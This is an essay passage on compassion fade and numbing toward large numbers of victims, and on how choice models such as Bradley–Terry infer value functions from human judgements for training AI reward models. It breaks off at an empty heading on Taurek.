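Studies of compassion fade vary the number of people who would benefit. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. Treating the group cost the same in total as treating the one child, so the same money would save eight times as many children. People still gave more for the single child. *The identified victim effect* (2005) reports that identifying the children in a group had essentially no effect on contributions. Participants felt the most distress when there was a single identified child.

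In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested whether the decline starts with the second child. They showed Swedish students photographs and names of children in need and asked how many Swedish crowns they would give. The elasticities below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Experiment | Number of children | Mean donation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money, 208 students | 1 to 2 | 37.7 to 26.3 | −0.52 |
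| Real money, 168 students | 1 to 2 | 24.5 to 21.5 | −0.19 |
| Real money, 107 students who saw every group size | 1 to 8 | 24.9 to 21.3 | −0.08 |
| Hypothetical money, unrelated children | 1 to 8 | 31.8 to 20.0 | −0.22 |
| Hypothetical money, children in one family | 1 to 8 | 31.8 to 32.1 | 0.00 |

Donations fell in every experiment with unrelated children, but by less when the money was real. Västfjäll and colleagues report the result for 168 students as significant at the 5 per cent level, but this is true only for a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

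The last two rows come from one experiment with 131 students in five groups. When a single photograph showed the children as a family, the decline disappeared. Västfjäll and colleagues see this as a way to combat compassion fade, and it would be useful to a charity. But eight siblings still attracted only as much money as one child, so the students were responding to the family as one unit.

Västfjäll and colleagues think that attention and warm feelings are strongest for one person and weaken when people spread them over several. In the experiment with 107 students, they measured electrical activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling. This activity was highest when students saw one child and lower when they saw two or eight. Students with more of it tended to give more when they saw a single child. Activity in a muscle associated with negative feelings did not predict donations.

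Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne offered a different explanation in 2011, arguing that people suppress their feelings in advance because they expect the needs of a large group to overwhelm them. In their experiments, only people who were relatively skilled at regulating their emotions felt less sympathy for eight victims than for one. Expecting to be asked for help also mattered, because it gave people a motive to feel less. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that their participants' donations fell along with positive feeling, which suppressing distress does not easily explain.

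Both processes could occur. The difference matters when collecting moral judgements, because people who rate outcomes for an AI company do not expect to be asked for money. If Cameron and Payne are right, compassion fade should be weaker in such ratings than in donations, but if attention is the cause, there is no reason for it to be weaker.

### Larger samples

The evidence that concern falls as the number of victims rises is weaker than these experiments suggest. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found a negative effect of group size. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and those about many.

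In 2019, another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, up from about 120 people in the original. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said how much of it they would give to save one child or eight. They offered about $3 on average in both cases, and their distress and sympathy did not depend on the number of children either. Many participants offered the full $5, which makes differences in giving harder to detect, but this limit would not explain why their feelings were the same.

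Researchers have had similar trouble with the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular person than for victims known only as statistics. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported that people cared more about a victim who had already been chosen, even if they learned nothing else about the person. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that teaching donors about the effect reduced giving overall, because donors gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones.

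In 2024, Maier and colleagues published a replication of the 2007 work and found no identifiable-victim effect. FORRT's replication database entry *Sympathy and callousness* gives an effect size of .000, with an upper limit of .003, so identifiability explained at most about 0.3 per cent of the variation. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had found a weak correlation of 0.05 across 41 effects. When Maier and colleagues adjusted those data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

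These failed replications count against the claim that giving falls as the number of victims rises, but they do not show that people value lives in proportion to their number. If people will give $3 for one child and $3 for eight, the elasticity is zero, while valuing each life equally requires an elasticity of 1. For someone fitting a value function, it therefore makes little difference whether the elasticity is −0.1 or 0.

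People respond more when they have a larger budget to spend. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 participants to imagine being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. For projects in Britain, they allotted an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five and £721 per person to save 32. The total rose from about £13,200 for one person to £23,100 for 32, an elasticity of 0.16. The £100,000 limit had little effect on these amounts, since no more than three participants reached it on any of these projects. For 10,812 people they allotted only £7.04 per person, but the limit capped that amount at £9.25.

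The same participants also lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real people at risk of death. Responses in some brain areas weakened as the number of people at risk in Britain grew. For people abroad, responses were strongest for moderate numbers and weaker for single lives and the largest groups. Responses to possible losses of lottery credits instead increased with the amount. So the participants' spending followed a numbing curve, while their brain responses to lives in Britain looked more like compassion fade. This difference is only suggestive because it comes from 25 people doing two different tasks.

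Numbing may also affect what people write, which matters for language models because they learn from human text. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* describes Bhatia and colleagues' analysis of news and social media posts, which found that fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. But texts that mention few deaths probably also differ in subject from those that mention many. For example, a murder has one victim and a culprit to be angry with, while a very large death toll often appears in a history or a statistical summary.

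### Wrongdoing and punishment

Ratings of wrongness concern what someone did as well as what happened. A surgeon who operates while drunk is about equally reckless whether one patient dies or two, so a person could rate the two cases the same without being numb to the second death. A lower rating when there are more victims is harder to defend.

In two laboratory studies reported in 2011, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that participants judged a crime less severe and recommended less punishment when it had more victims. They called this the scope-severity paradox. They also found the pattern in real jury verdicts, though cases with many victims may differ from other cases in ways that affect the verdict. They attribute the paradox to identifiability, because people can picture a few victims more easily than a crowd. If that explanation is right, the failed replications of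 the identifiable-victim effect are a reason for caution about the paradox too.

*A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* describes a similar experiment from 2016 about a dentist who had harmed one, three or ten patients. Participants said how strongly they supported suspending his licence and suing him for malpractice, and gave the lowest compensation that would be enough for each victim. The total in the last column is the compensation per victim multiplied by the number of victims.

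| Victims | Support for sanctions | Compensation per victim | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 | 2,562 | 2,562 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 981 | 2,943 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 1,444 | 14,444 |

Compensation per victim was about twice as high when there was one victim as when there were several, and it did not differ significantly between three and ten victims. Support for sanctions was also highest when the dentist had harmed only one person. Total compensation still rose with the number of victims, with an elasticity of about 0.75 between one and ten.

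The same people's answers could therefore produce two different value functions. One fitted to their support for sanctions would rate harm to ten people as less bad than harm to one, while one fitted to total compensation would rate it as between five and six times as bad. Compensation is closer to what a value function over outcomes should measure, because it depends on what the victims lost, whereas sanctions also depend on what people think of the dentist.

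### Sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by killing another. The best-known example is pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five. In 2014, Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied the number of people saved in such dilemmas. Participants were more willing to accept one death to save 500 people than to save five. Time pressure and a distracting mental task made them less willing to accept the sacrifice when it saved few people, but had little effect when it saved hundreds.

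This shows that numbers can influence judgements of permissibility, but it doesn't show how fast value rises with them. Suppose a judge accepts killing *K* people to save *S* when

*v*(*S*) − *v*(*K*) > *c*,

where *v* is the value of lives and *c* is the strength of the judge's objection to killing. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five but would do it to save 500 could have a linear *v* and a *c* between 4 and 499. The same answers fit a square root and a *c* between about 1.2 and 21.4.

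Researchers could learn more by varying the number killed. Killing one person to save 50 has a net value of 49 if *v* is linear and 6.1 if it is a square root. Killing 100 people to save 200 has a net value of 100 if *v* is linear and 4.1 if it is a square root. A judge who finds the first plan more acceptable may therefore have a concave value function, or may object more strongly to killing as the number killed grows. If the objection adds the equivalent of more than about half a life per person killed, a judge who counts all lives equally will also prefer the first plan.

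This difficulty mostly doesn't arise when people choose between two plans that both risk accidental deaths. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to choose how to respond to a derailed train that was leaking toxic chemicals. Plan A had an equal chance of causing 60 deaths or 40. Plan B had an equal chance of causing 150 deaths or none. About half the students chose plan B, although it would kill 75 people on average, compared with 50 for plan A.

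The other students saw a version of plan B in which the better outcome included the death of one, two or three named engineers, shown in photographs. The share who chose plan B was 34 per cent with one engineer, 33 per cent with two and 40 per cent with three. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that concern for the engineers may have begun to fade as their number grew, but the rise from 33 to 40 per cent was not statistically significant. The larger drop, from about half to 34 per cent, is also hard to interpret, because adding one engineer both gave the plan an identifiable victim and removed the chance that nobody would die.

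Psychophysical numbing can explain why so many students chose plan B. If the badness of a death toll is its square root, plan A has an expected badness of 7.0 and the original plan B only 6.1, because the difference between 60 deaths and 150 counts for less than the difference between 40 deaths and none. Even with three engineers, plan B is very slightly better by this measure. A system that learned to measure harm this way would choose plan B in every version, and on average at least 25 more people would die than under plan A.

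## What choices reveal about value

A square-root value function fits the students' choices about the derailed train only if they compared the expected badness of the two plans and made no errors. Under other assumptions about how people choose, other value functions would fit the same choices. Inferring values from choices therefore requires a choice model, which links the difference in value between two options to the probability that a person picks one of them.

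### From choices to utilities

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *v*(A) and *v*(B) are the values of two options, the probability of choosing A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v*(A) − *v*(B)))).

This is a logistic function of the difference in value. When the values are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent. To get from choices to values, one solves for the gap:

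*v*(A) − *v*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose judges pick a plan that saves 200 people over one that saves 100 in two-thirds of cases. The odds are 2 to 1, so the gap in value is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they also pick 400 over 200 in two-thirds of cases, a researcher can set *v*(100) to 0 and get *v*(200) = 0.69 and *v*(400) = 1.39. These values imply that judges will pick 400 over 100 in four-fifths of cases, which the researcher can check. Real answers never fit perfectly, so researchers look for the values that make the whole set of answers most probable. Developers train reward models in much the same way, except that a neural network computes the values.

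The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. He supposed that each option gives a person a momentary impression, equal to its value plus a normally distributed error, and that the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation *s*, then

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*v*(A) − *v*(B)) / (√2 *s*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The two formulas are hard to tell apart in practice. If both give 66.7 per cent for some gap, Bradley–Terry gives 80.0 per cent for a gap twice as large and Thurstone 80.5.

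Neither formula gives value a natural unit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(*βR*), where *R* is the action's reward and *β* measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by *β*. Doubling *β* and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a careful judge with weaker feelings and a less careful judge with stronger feelings can show the same pattern of choices.

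Both formulas also leave the zero point undefined, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the gaps between them. The choices in the example show that going from 100 to 200 people is worth as much as going from 200 to 400, but not how many times better it is to save 400 people than 100. That would require a comparison with saving nobody, but almost everyone would rather save 100 people than nobody.

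### Unanimous choices

Unanimous judgements are a problem for formulas that estimate the size of a gap in value from how often people waver or disagree. If every judge prefers saving 2,000 people to saving 1,000, the odds are infinite, and the fitted gap grows without limit unless the researcher adds a penalty for large values, in which case the penalty determines the gap. Every increasing value function fits such data, whether linear, logarithmic or bounded.

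Nearly unanimous choices measure the gap in value little better than unanimous ones. If 67 of 100 judges choose the larger rescue, the estimated gap is 0.71, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1. If 99 do, the estimate is 4.6, with an interval of about 2.6 to 6.6. If all 100 do, any gap above about 3.5 is reasonably compatible with the data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result about an observer who watches the repeated choices of someone still learning what they want, and tries to infer the rewards. If the observer can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best action eventually vanishes, the observer can work out which action is best. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is, because a person who stops making mistakes no longer reveals how much worse the other actions are. If the person instead keeps making errors according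 to the formula with *β*, the observer can recover the sizes of the gaps from how often the person chooses each action, provided that *β* is known.

### How a logarithm appears

Suppose judges' choices between two rescues depend only on the ratio of the numbers. If they pick 2,000 over 1,000 two times in three, they also pick 200 over 100 two times in three. A linear value function with errors of constant size cannot produce this pattern. If 1,000 extra lives create a gap in value of 0.69, then 100 extra lives create a gap of only 0.069, and judges would pick 200 over 100 just 52 per cent of the time.

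To find the value function that does produce the pattern under Bradley–Terry, write *g*(*r*) for the gap in value when one number is *r* times the other. Going from 100 people to 600 must give the same total gap whether one goes directly or through 200, so *g*(6) = *g*(2) + *g*(3). In general,

*g*(*rs*) = *g*(*r*) + *g*(*s*).

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, so

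*v*(*N*) = *k* ln *N* + *c*.

Since doubling the number gives a gap of ln 2 in this example, *k* is 1. The constant *c* can be anything.

The same result looks different in Bradley and Terry's original notation, which gives each option a strength, e^*v*, and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to that strength. Here the strength of a rescue is proportional to *N*, so judges choose *N*₂ over *N*₁ with probability *N*₂ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂). Researchers could conclude that judges value lives in proportion to their number if they reported strengths, or logarithmically if they reported *v*. Neither conclusion is safe, because *k* depends on how often judges err. If judges picked the larger rescue three times in four when it saved twice as many people, *k* would be 1.58 and the strength would be proportional to *N*^1.58.

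Now consider a judge who values every life equally but has only a rough sense of how large numbers are. This judge's impression of *N* is ln *N* plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation *ν*. A constant error in the logarithm is a proportional error in the number, so the judge is as likely to confuse 1,000 with 2,000 as 100 with 200. If the judge always picks the plan that seems to save more people, the probability of picking *N*₂ is

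*P* = Φ(ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁) / (√2 *ν*)).

This is exactly Thurstone's formula for a judge with a logarithmic value function. With *ν* = 1.14, the judge picks 2,000 over 1,000 two times in three. When one number is ten times the other, the judge picks the larger 92 per cent of the time. The logarithmic function under Bradley–Terry gives 91 per cent, and a researcher would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. The judge's own value function does not appear in the formula. Someone who valued lives by the square or the square root of the number saved would make the same choices, since any increasing function favours the plan that seems to save more.

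Researchers who fit logarithmic curves to the choices of language models face the same ambiguity.

### A gamble between the two explanations

A choice that involves risk can distinguish these two judges. Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save 1,000. The judge with a linear value function values the gamble at 5,000 and the certain rescue at 1,000, so takes the gamble. The judge who uses ln(1 + *N*) values them at 4.6 and 6.9, so takes the certain rescue.

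A single choice only separates value functions that favour the gamble, such as the square root, from those that favour certainty, such as the bounded function from the flood example. Researchers can learn more by varying the number of people saved for certain until the judge finds that option exactly as good as the gamble.

| Value function | Certain rescue as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving 10,000 |
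|---|---|
| *N* | 5,000 |
| √*N* | 2,500 |
| 1 − e^(−*N*/1,000) | 693 |
| ln(1 + *N*) | 99 |

These numbers assume that judges weigh outcomes by their probabilities, have no separate dislike of risk and correctly perceive the numbers they are given. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) models choices about money when the last assumption fails, and one can apply the model to lives.

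In the model, people know that their impressions are unreliable and correct for it. When a number seems unusually large, part of the reason is probably error, so they adjust their estimate towards the numbers they normally meet. The adjusted estimate grows as *N*^*β*, with

*β* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ν*²),

where *σ* is the spread of the logarithms of the numbers they expect. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formula.) Someone who simply wants the highest average payoff will then be indifferent between a certain amount *C* and a chance *p* of a larger amount *X* when *X*/*C* = (1/*p*)^(1/*β*). With perfect perception, *β* is 1 and the person accepts any better than fair gamble. With errors, *β* is below 1 and the person appears to dislike risk.

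If the numbers in the study are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 10,000, *σ* is about 1.33, and *β* is 0.58 for the judge with *ν* = 1.14. This judge needs a 50 per cent gamble to offer about 3.3 times the certain rescue instead of twice as much. A researcher who ignored perception would conclude that the judge's value function was *N*^0.58. The gamble between 10,000 and 1,000 still works as a test because it offers ten times the certain rescue. The judge would accept it about three times in four, while a judge with a logarithmic value function and Bradley–Terry errors would accept it about one time in eleven.

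### Evidence for errors about magnitude

The model comes from research on how people estimate quantities. When people judge the number of dots in a picture without counting, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the average estimate. Their estimates also rise more slowly than the true number, and more slowly still when they do a second task at the same time. Khaw and colleagues cite evidence that people use a similar approximate sense of quantity for written numerals, for instance when they estimate prices from memory.

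To test the model, researchers gave 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each between a guaranteed amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a sum up to four times as large. They avoided round numbers to discourage exact calculation, and repeated every choice several times in random order. How often students took the gamble depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two sums, although the pattern was a little different for the largest guaranteed amount. The model with errors of perception fitted the choices better than models in which people have a curved utility function for money and make errors of constant size.

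Other experiments that Khaw and colleagues review support the explanation. People whose choices are more random also tend to avoid risk more, and a distracting mental task makes people appear more averse to risk. There would be no obvious reason to expect either effect if the apparent risk aversion were a true preference.

But errors in perceiving numbers are probably too small to make someone waver between saving 2,000 people and saving 1,000. Khaw and colleagues needed a *ν* of only 0.07 to fit one participant's choices in a 1951 experiment, and the judge above has about 16 times as much error. With a *ν* of 0.07, a judge would practically never pick the smaller of two rescues when one was twice the size of the other. Khaw and colleagues also accept that people offered a choice between a certain $20 and a certain $22 would never take the $20 by mistake. If judges waver at a ratio of two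 to one, they are presumably responding to other features of the options, answering carelessly, or unsure what the numbers should mean for their decision.

People are often unsure which decision is best for them. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 main experiments on decisions such as how much to save, how hard to work and how much to give away. Each experiment varied one relevant quantity, and after each decision participants said how sure they were that it was their best one. In 28 of the 30 experiments, decisions responded less to the quantity when people were less sure. On average, the response was a third weaker at 50 per cent uncertainty than at 0 per cent.

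In one of 30 experiments, participants judged how much society should pay for a vaccine, given the number of people it would keep from getting sick. The link between uncertainty and a weak response to that number was among the statistically clearest of the 30. So some of the weak response to numbers of people probably reflects difficulty in deciding, as Toma and Bell concluded from their work with federal employees.

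Enke and colleagues also suggest why responses flatten. Most people know how to answer when the quantity is zero, because a vaccine that prevents no illness is worth nothing. As the number grows, they become less sure and their answers stay closer to some middling default. The answers would then trace a concave curve even if the best answers lay on a straight line. In the eight experiments with objectively correct answers, participants' responses were more concave than the correct ones. In the vaccine experiment, nobody knows the correct curve, and people who feel unsure may also have different values. Enke and colleagues do not rule out that flattening sometimes reflects preferences.

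Better incentives and comparisons may not remove the problem. Paying ten times as much made no meaningful difference in the experiments that tested it. The evidence was mixed on whether people responded more strongly when they had to compare their answers for different quantities side by side.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that collecting every kind of choice a judge could make would not be enough to determine what the judge values. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes and turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees the behaviour but neither the reward function nor the planner that produced it.

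For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Suppose a coordinator always sends the boats where they will save the most people. She may want to save lives and plan well, want people to die and plan so badly that she always picks the worst option for her purpose, or care about nothing and follow a habit. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how she would act in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish between the explanations.

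When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that preferring simplicity does not help here. The habit explanation only has to describe the behaviour, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. The explanation with reversed wishes and reversed planning is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. Their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely, but the language would have to be rather contrived for the argument to fail.

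The logarithmic judge and the judge with a poor sense of number are a mild case of the same problem. The gamble distinguishes them only because we assumed that each maximises expected value, given what they perceive. If a judge takes the certain 1,000, a researcher can still claim that the judge values lives linearly by adding a dislike of risk to the planner.

No one seriously believes that the coordinator wants people to die. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that we must share assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions. They call these normative assumptions and argue that designers have to give them to a system, because it cannot learn them from observation. People agree less about which judgements are irrational when the judgements concern numbers of victims. If a judge says that 10,000 deaths are twice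 as bad as 100, people can reasonably disagree about whether the judge is making a mistake or expressing a value.

### Assumptions that help

The Bradley–Terry model already contains one normative assumption, that people's errors are random and favour the better option. It works badly when errors are systematic. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, give the example of a ship's captain who most wants to reach port A, but knows that she makes mistakes when tired and that the way there passes through dangerous waters. She heads for port B, which she likes less, because the route forgives errors. The standard methods of inferring rewards could not recover her real preferences from any number of voyages. Çelikok and colleagues show how to describe the rewards that are compatible with her behaviour if one includes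 her limitations in the model. (The "concave utility" in their title concerns how often an agent visits each state, rather than numbers of people.)

A rescue coordinator could be in the captain's position. If a town is harder to plan for than a village, she may send the boats to the village because she expects to make fewer mistakes there. A researcher who did not know her reason would underestimate how much she valued the people in the town.

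Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring errors on tasks with known answers. They could ask judges to compare quantities or add up casualties, estimate *ν* from the mistakes, and keep that value fixed when they fit the value function. Khaw and colleagues report that people who perceive numbers less precisely in a separate task also make more random choices between lotteries and avoid risk more, so the errors carry over to choices to some extent. Keeping *ν* fixed assumes that they carry over fully, but a judge might be good at adding up deaths and still not know how much the total should matter.

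### Tasks that reveal curvature

Misjudged probabilities can also distort answers to the simple gamble above. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2019) links people's uncertainty about their decisions to a well-known tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If a judge with a linear value function treats 50 per cent as 40, the certain rescue that matches the gamble is 4,000 people. A judge with the value function *N*^0.76 and an accurate sense of probability gives the same answer. Changing the number of lives at stake would not distinguish the two judges, since both always name 40 per cent of the number the gamble could save.

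One solution is to use gambles in which both outcomes save someone. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be good or bad. Plan A saves 1,000 people in good weather and 500 in bad. Plan B saves *x* people in good weather and 100 in bad. The researcher adjusts *x* until the judge is indifferent, calls the answer *x*₁, and then repeats the question with *x*₁ in place of 1,000 to get *x*₂. If *w* is the weight the judge gives to good weather, then

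*w*(*v*(*x*₁) − *v*(1,000)) = (1 − *w*)(*v*(500) − *v*(100)) = *w*(*v*(*x*₂) − *v*(*x*₁)).

The step from 1,000 to *x*₁ therefore has the same value as the step from *x*₁ to *x*₂, whatever *w* is. With accurate weights, the linear function gives 1,400 and 1,800, while the logarithm gives about 5,000 and 25,000. A linear judge who gives good weather a weight of only 0.4 answers 1,600 and 2,200, which are still evenly spaced. However, any error in the first answer carries over to the second.

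Another useful test is to describe the same gambles once as lives saved and once as deaths. Khaw and colleagues' model predicts that people who avoid risk when choosing between gains will seek it when choosing between losses. If a judge's answers reverse this way, at least some of the apparent curvature comes from how the judge handles the numbers rather than from a value function over outcomes.

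Trade-offs between harms can reveal the curvature of a value function even when every outcome is certain. Suppose one plan saves 100 people and 500 homes, another saves only people, and a judge finds them equally good when the second plan saves 102 people. The researcher then changes the first plan to save 10,000 people and the same 500 homes, and asks how many people the second plan must save to be equally good. The answer should be 10,002 if the value function is linear, about 10,020 if it is a square root and about 10,200 if it is a logarithm. With the bounded function from the flood example, no number of people would be enough to make up for the homes.

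This assumes that the value of the homes does not depend on how many people the plan saves. Some judges will refuse to trade lives for property. Others may notice that they first accepted two lives for 500 homes and add two again because the arithmetic is easy, which would make their value function look linear.

Researchers can test for such problems by checking whether different kinds of question lead to the same value function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, did this with language models that estimated what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The difference between the maximum prices the user would pay for two items should equal the price difference that would make the user indifferent between them. In six models, the two differed widely, and averaging over repeated answers did not remove the disagreement.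 The same test would work for human moral judgements, although the study does not show how consistent those are. If a judge's choices between gambles imply a logarithmic value function and their trade-offs imply a linear one, no single value function describes the judge.

Asking a judge the same question several times, in random order and among other questions, makes it possible to tell that judge's inconsistency apart from disagreement between judges. Pooled answers mix the two. Repetition works best with moderately difficult choices, because a judge who gives the same answer every time reveals only which option they rank higher, not by how much.

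Researchers could also repeat the questions under different conditions, such as with more time, a calculator or a distracting task. If a judge's estimated value function is *N*^0.6 under distraction and *N*^0.9 with time to think, at least part of the curvature was due to error. If it stays at *N*^0.6 while the judge's answers become more consistent, the judge is more likely to endorse the curvature.

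## Bias or bound: whether to correct the weak response to numbers

If judges' value functions still curve after checks of this kind, designers have to decide whether to train a system to reproduce the curve or to straighten it. Slovic and his colleagues treat the weak response to numbers as a bias. Others take it as evidence of what humans value, and some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up to a total.

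### The argument for a bias

The case for correction has four steps.

1. Each life matters equally, so each further person saved adds the same value.
2. People accept this when they think about it.
3. Their judgements about particular cases do not fit it.
4. Those judgements are therefore mistaken, and a system should not copy them.

The first step combines two claims. Treating lives equally means that it makes no difference who the victims are. The square root meets this condition because it gives any 100 people the same value as any other 100. A linear function is justified only if the value of saving one person also does not depend on how many others survive. Someone can believe that all lives matter equally and reject this further claim, so a survey about equality alone cannot establish the second step.

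Dickert and colleagues, who include Slovic, infer the linear function directly from the equal value of lives. They think most people in Western countries would probably accept that every life should be valued equally. In their view, moral feelings can be a good guide when few lives are at risk, but may not be when many are. They suggest remedies for institutions, such as cost-benefit analysis, thresholds that trigger action once a certain number of lives is at risk, and a requirement that officials give reasons for doing nothing.

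They illustrate the problem with two disasters in 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and attracted more than $3 billion in aid, or about $1,000 a person. The floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million people and attracted $2.2 billion, or $110 a person. They acknowledge that aid may have been more efficient in Pakistan. The number of people affected also does not show how badly each person suffered.

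Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues more bluntly in *One Life Against the World* that two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one. In his example, a man finds two deaf children asleep on a railway track, drags one clear, and then stops because he thinks he has already done an unimaginably good deed. Yudkowsky himself once turned a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment, and it felt as good to him as a major scientific insight. He concludes that such feelings are a very poor guide to how much good someone has done.

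The example counts against the view that one rescue uses up all the available value, but it does not show that value is linear in the number of children saved. If value grows with the square root of that number, saving the second child is worth 41 per cent as much as saving the first, which is ample reason to do it when the rescuer gives up almost nothing.

### A study in Vienna

Dickert and colleagues also tested whether people who accept a linear rule apply it. They asked 41 participants at the University of Vienna to imagine distributing up to €5,000 in an African village of 100 people, some of whom were short of food. Participants saw graphs of three programmes. As the number of people in need grew, the money rose proportionally in one programme, rose more and more slowly in another, and fell in the third. Nobody chose the third. The reported test statistic implies that 31 people chose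 the linear programme and 10 chose the one that levelled off.

The participants then chose between two food projects. One would save 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation, and the other 105 of 247. Most preferred the first project. The statistics imply that 24 of the 36 people counted in this comparison did so. At most 10 of these 24 had chosen the programme that levelled off, so at least 14 people chose the linear programme and then the project that would save fewer lives.

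This demonstration of inconsistency is neat but very small, and the result for the food projects was only just significant (p = 0.045). The projects also differed by only three lives. A participant who gave a little weight to leaving 13 people without help instead of 142 would choose the first project, but might switch if the second saved 150. The question did not include the projects' costs.

The two tasks were also about different things. The linear programme gives every hungry person the same amount of money, so someone could choose it because it is fair, without any view on how the value of saved lives adds up. In the second task, the participants who chose to save 102 lives over 105 were presumably responding to the proportion saved. Their choice is no evidence for a concave value function, since every function in the flood example ranks 105 lives above 102.

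### Values as what people choose

One reply to the bias argument is that a value function only summarises what people choose, so there is nothing for their judgements to be wrong about. If the value implied by people's choices never rises in proportion to the number of lives, nobody has a linear value function, and the flat response is evidence that human utility is bounded. This approach suits economists who want to predict behaviour. It also has some appeal for AI, because it stops designers from replacing the public's values with their own in the name of correcting bias.

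Choices that barely change as the number of victims grows are weak evidence that the value people place on saving lives has a ceiling. Over any limited range of numbers, a function with a ceiling can look much like one that keeps rising slowly. People also choose differently when the question changes. The federal employees in Toma and Bell's study responded more strongly to impact when they saw two programmes side by side. Picking the linear programme in Vienna was as much a choice as picking the project that saved 102 people. Anyone who identifies values with choices therefore needs some other standard to decide which choices count.

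Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject equating people's preferences with their values. A preference shows only that a person ranks one option above another, and they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Without knowing those reasons, one cannot reliably extend a person's preferences to new cases in ways the person would endorse. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

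A judge comparing two rescues might consider the number of people saved, the survival of a community and the danger to the crews. The judge could count every life fully and then, when weighing these considerations against each other, be unsure how many lives would balance the loss of a community. A researcher who saw only the final choices might conclude that the judge valued each additional life less.

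Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. This allows for mistakes without assuming that the linear answer is correct, since people may deliberate for a long time and still give a curved answer.

### Whether further lives add less value

One can also defend the curve by arguing that people, though they can be wrong about value, are right that the ten-thousandth life saved adds less than the first. But the ten-thousandth person loses just as much by dying as the first does. If total value rises more slowly as the numbers grow, the reason must be something other than what each victim loses.

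Suppose a flood threatens an island whose people speak a language found nowhere else. The first few hundred survivors may be enough to keep the language alive. If so, its survival doesn't depend on saving the next thousand. Dickert and colleagues mention a similar possibility, suggested by a reviewer. If the aim is to save enough people for a group to survive, value could rise sharply up to the necessary number and then level off.

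Other reasons point the opposite way. Most people are someone's parent, friend or colleague, so each death makes other lives worse, and the survivors of a very large disaster have fewer people to turn to. A designer can include all these considerations by adding separate terms for languages, communities and bereavement, while still counting the lives themselves linearly.

This defence also has to specify which number the curve applies to. Suppose the value of the world is the logarithm of the number of people alive, about 8 billion. The value of saving 10,000 people relative to saving 100 is then

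[ln(8,000,010,000) − ln(8,000,000,000)] / [ln(8,000,000,100) − ln(8,000,000,000)] ≈ 99.9999.

Even a logarithm is practically a straight line over the range of any ordinary rescue, unless it starts again from zero with each disaster. It would have to do so to make saving 10,000 people only twice as good as saving 100. The value of saving a particular woman would then depend on how many other people were rescued from the same flood, and would rise if officials recorded the flood as two separate ones, though it is hard to think of a moral reason for either.

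### Taurek's coin

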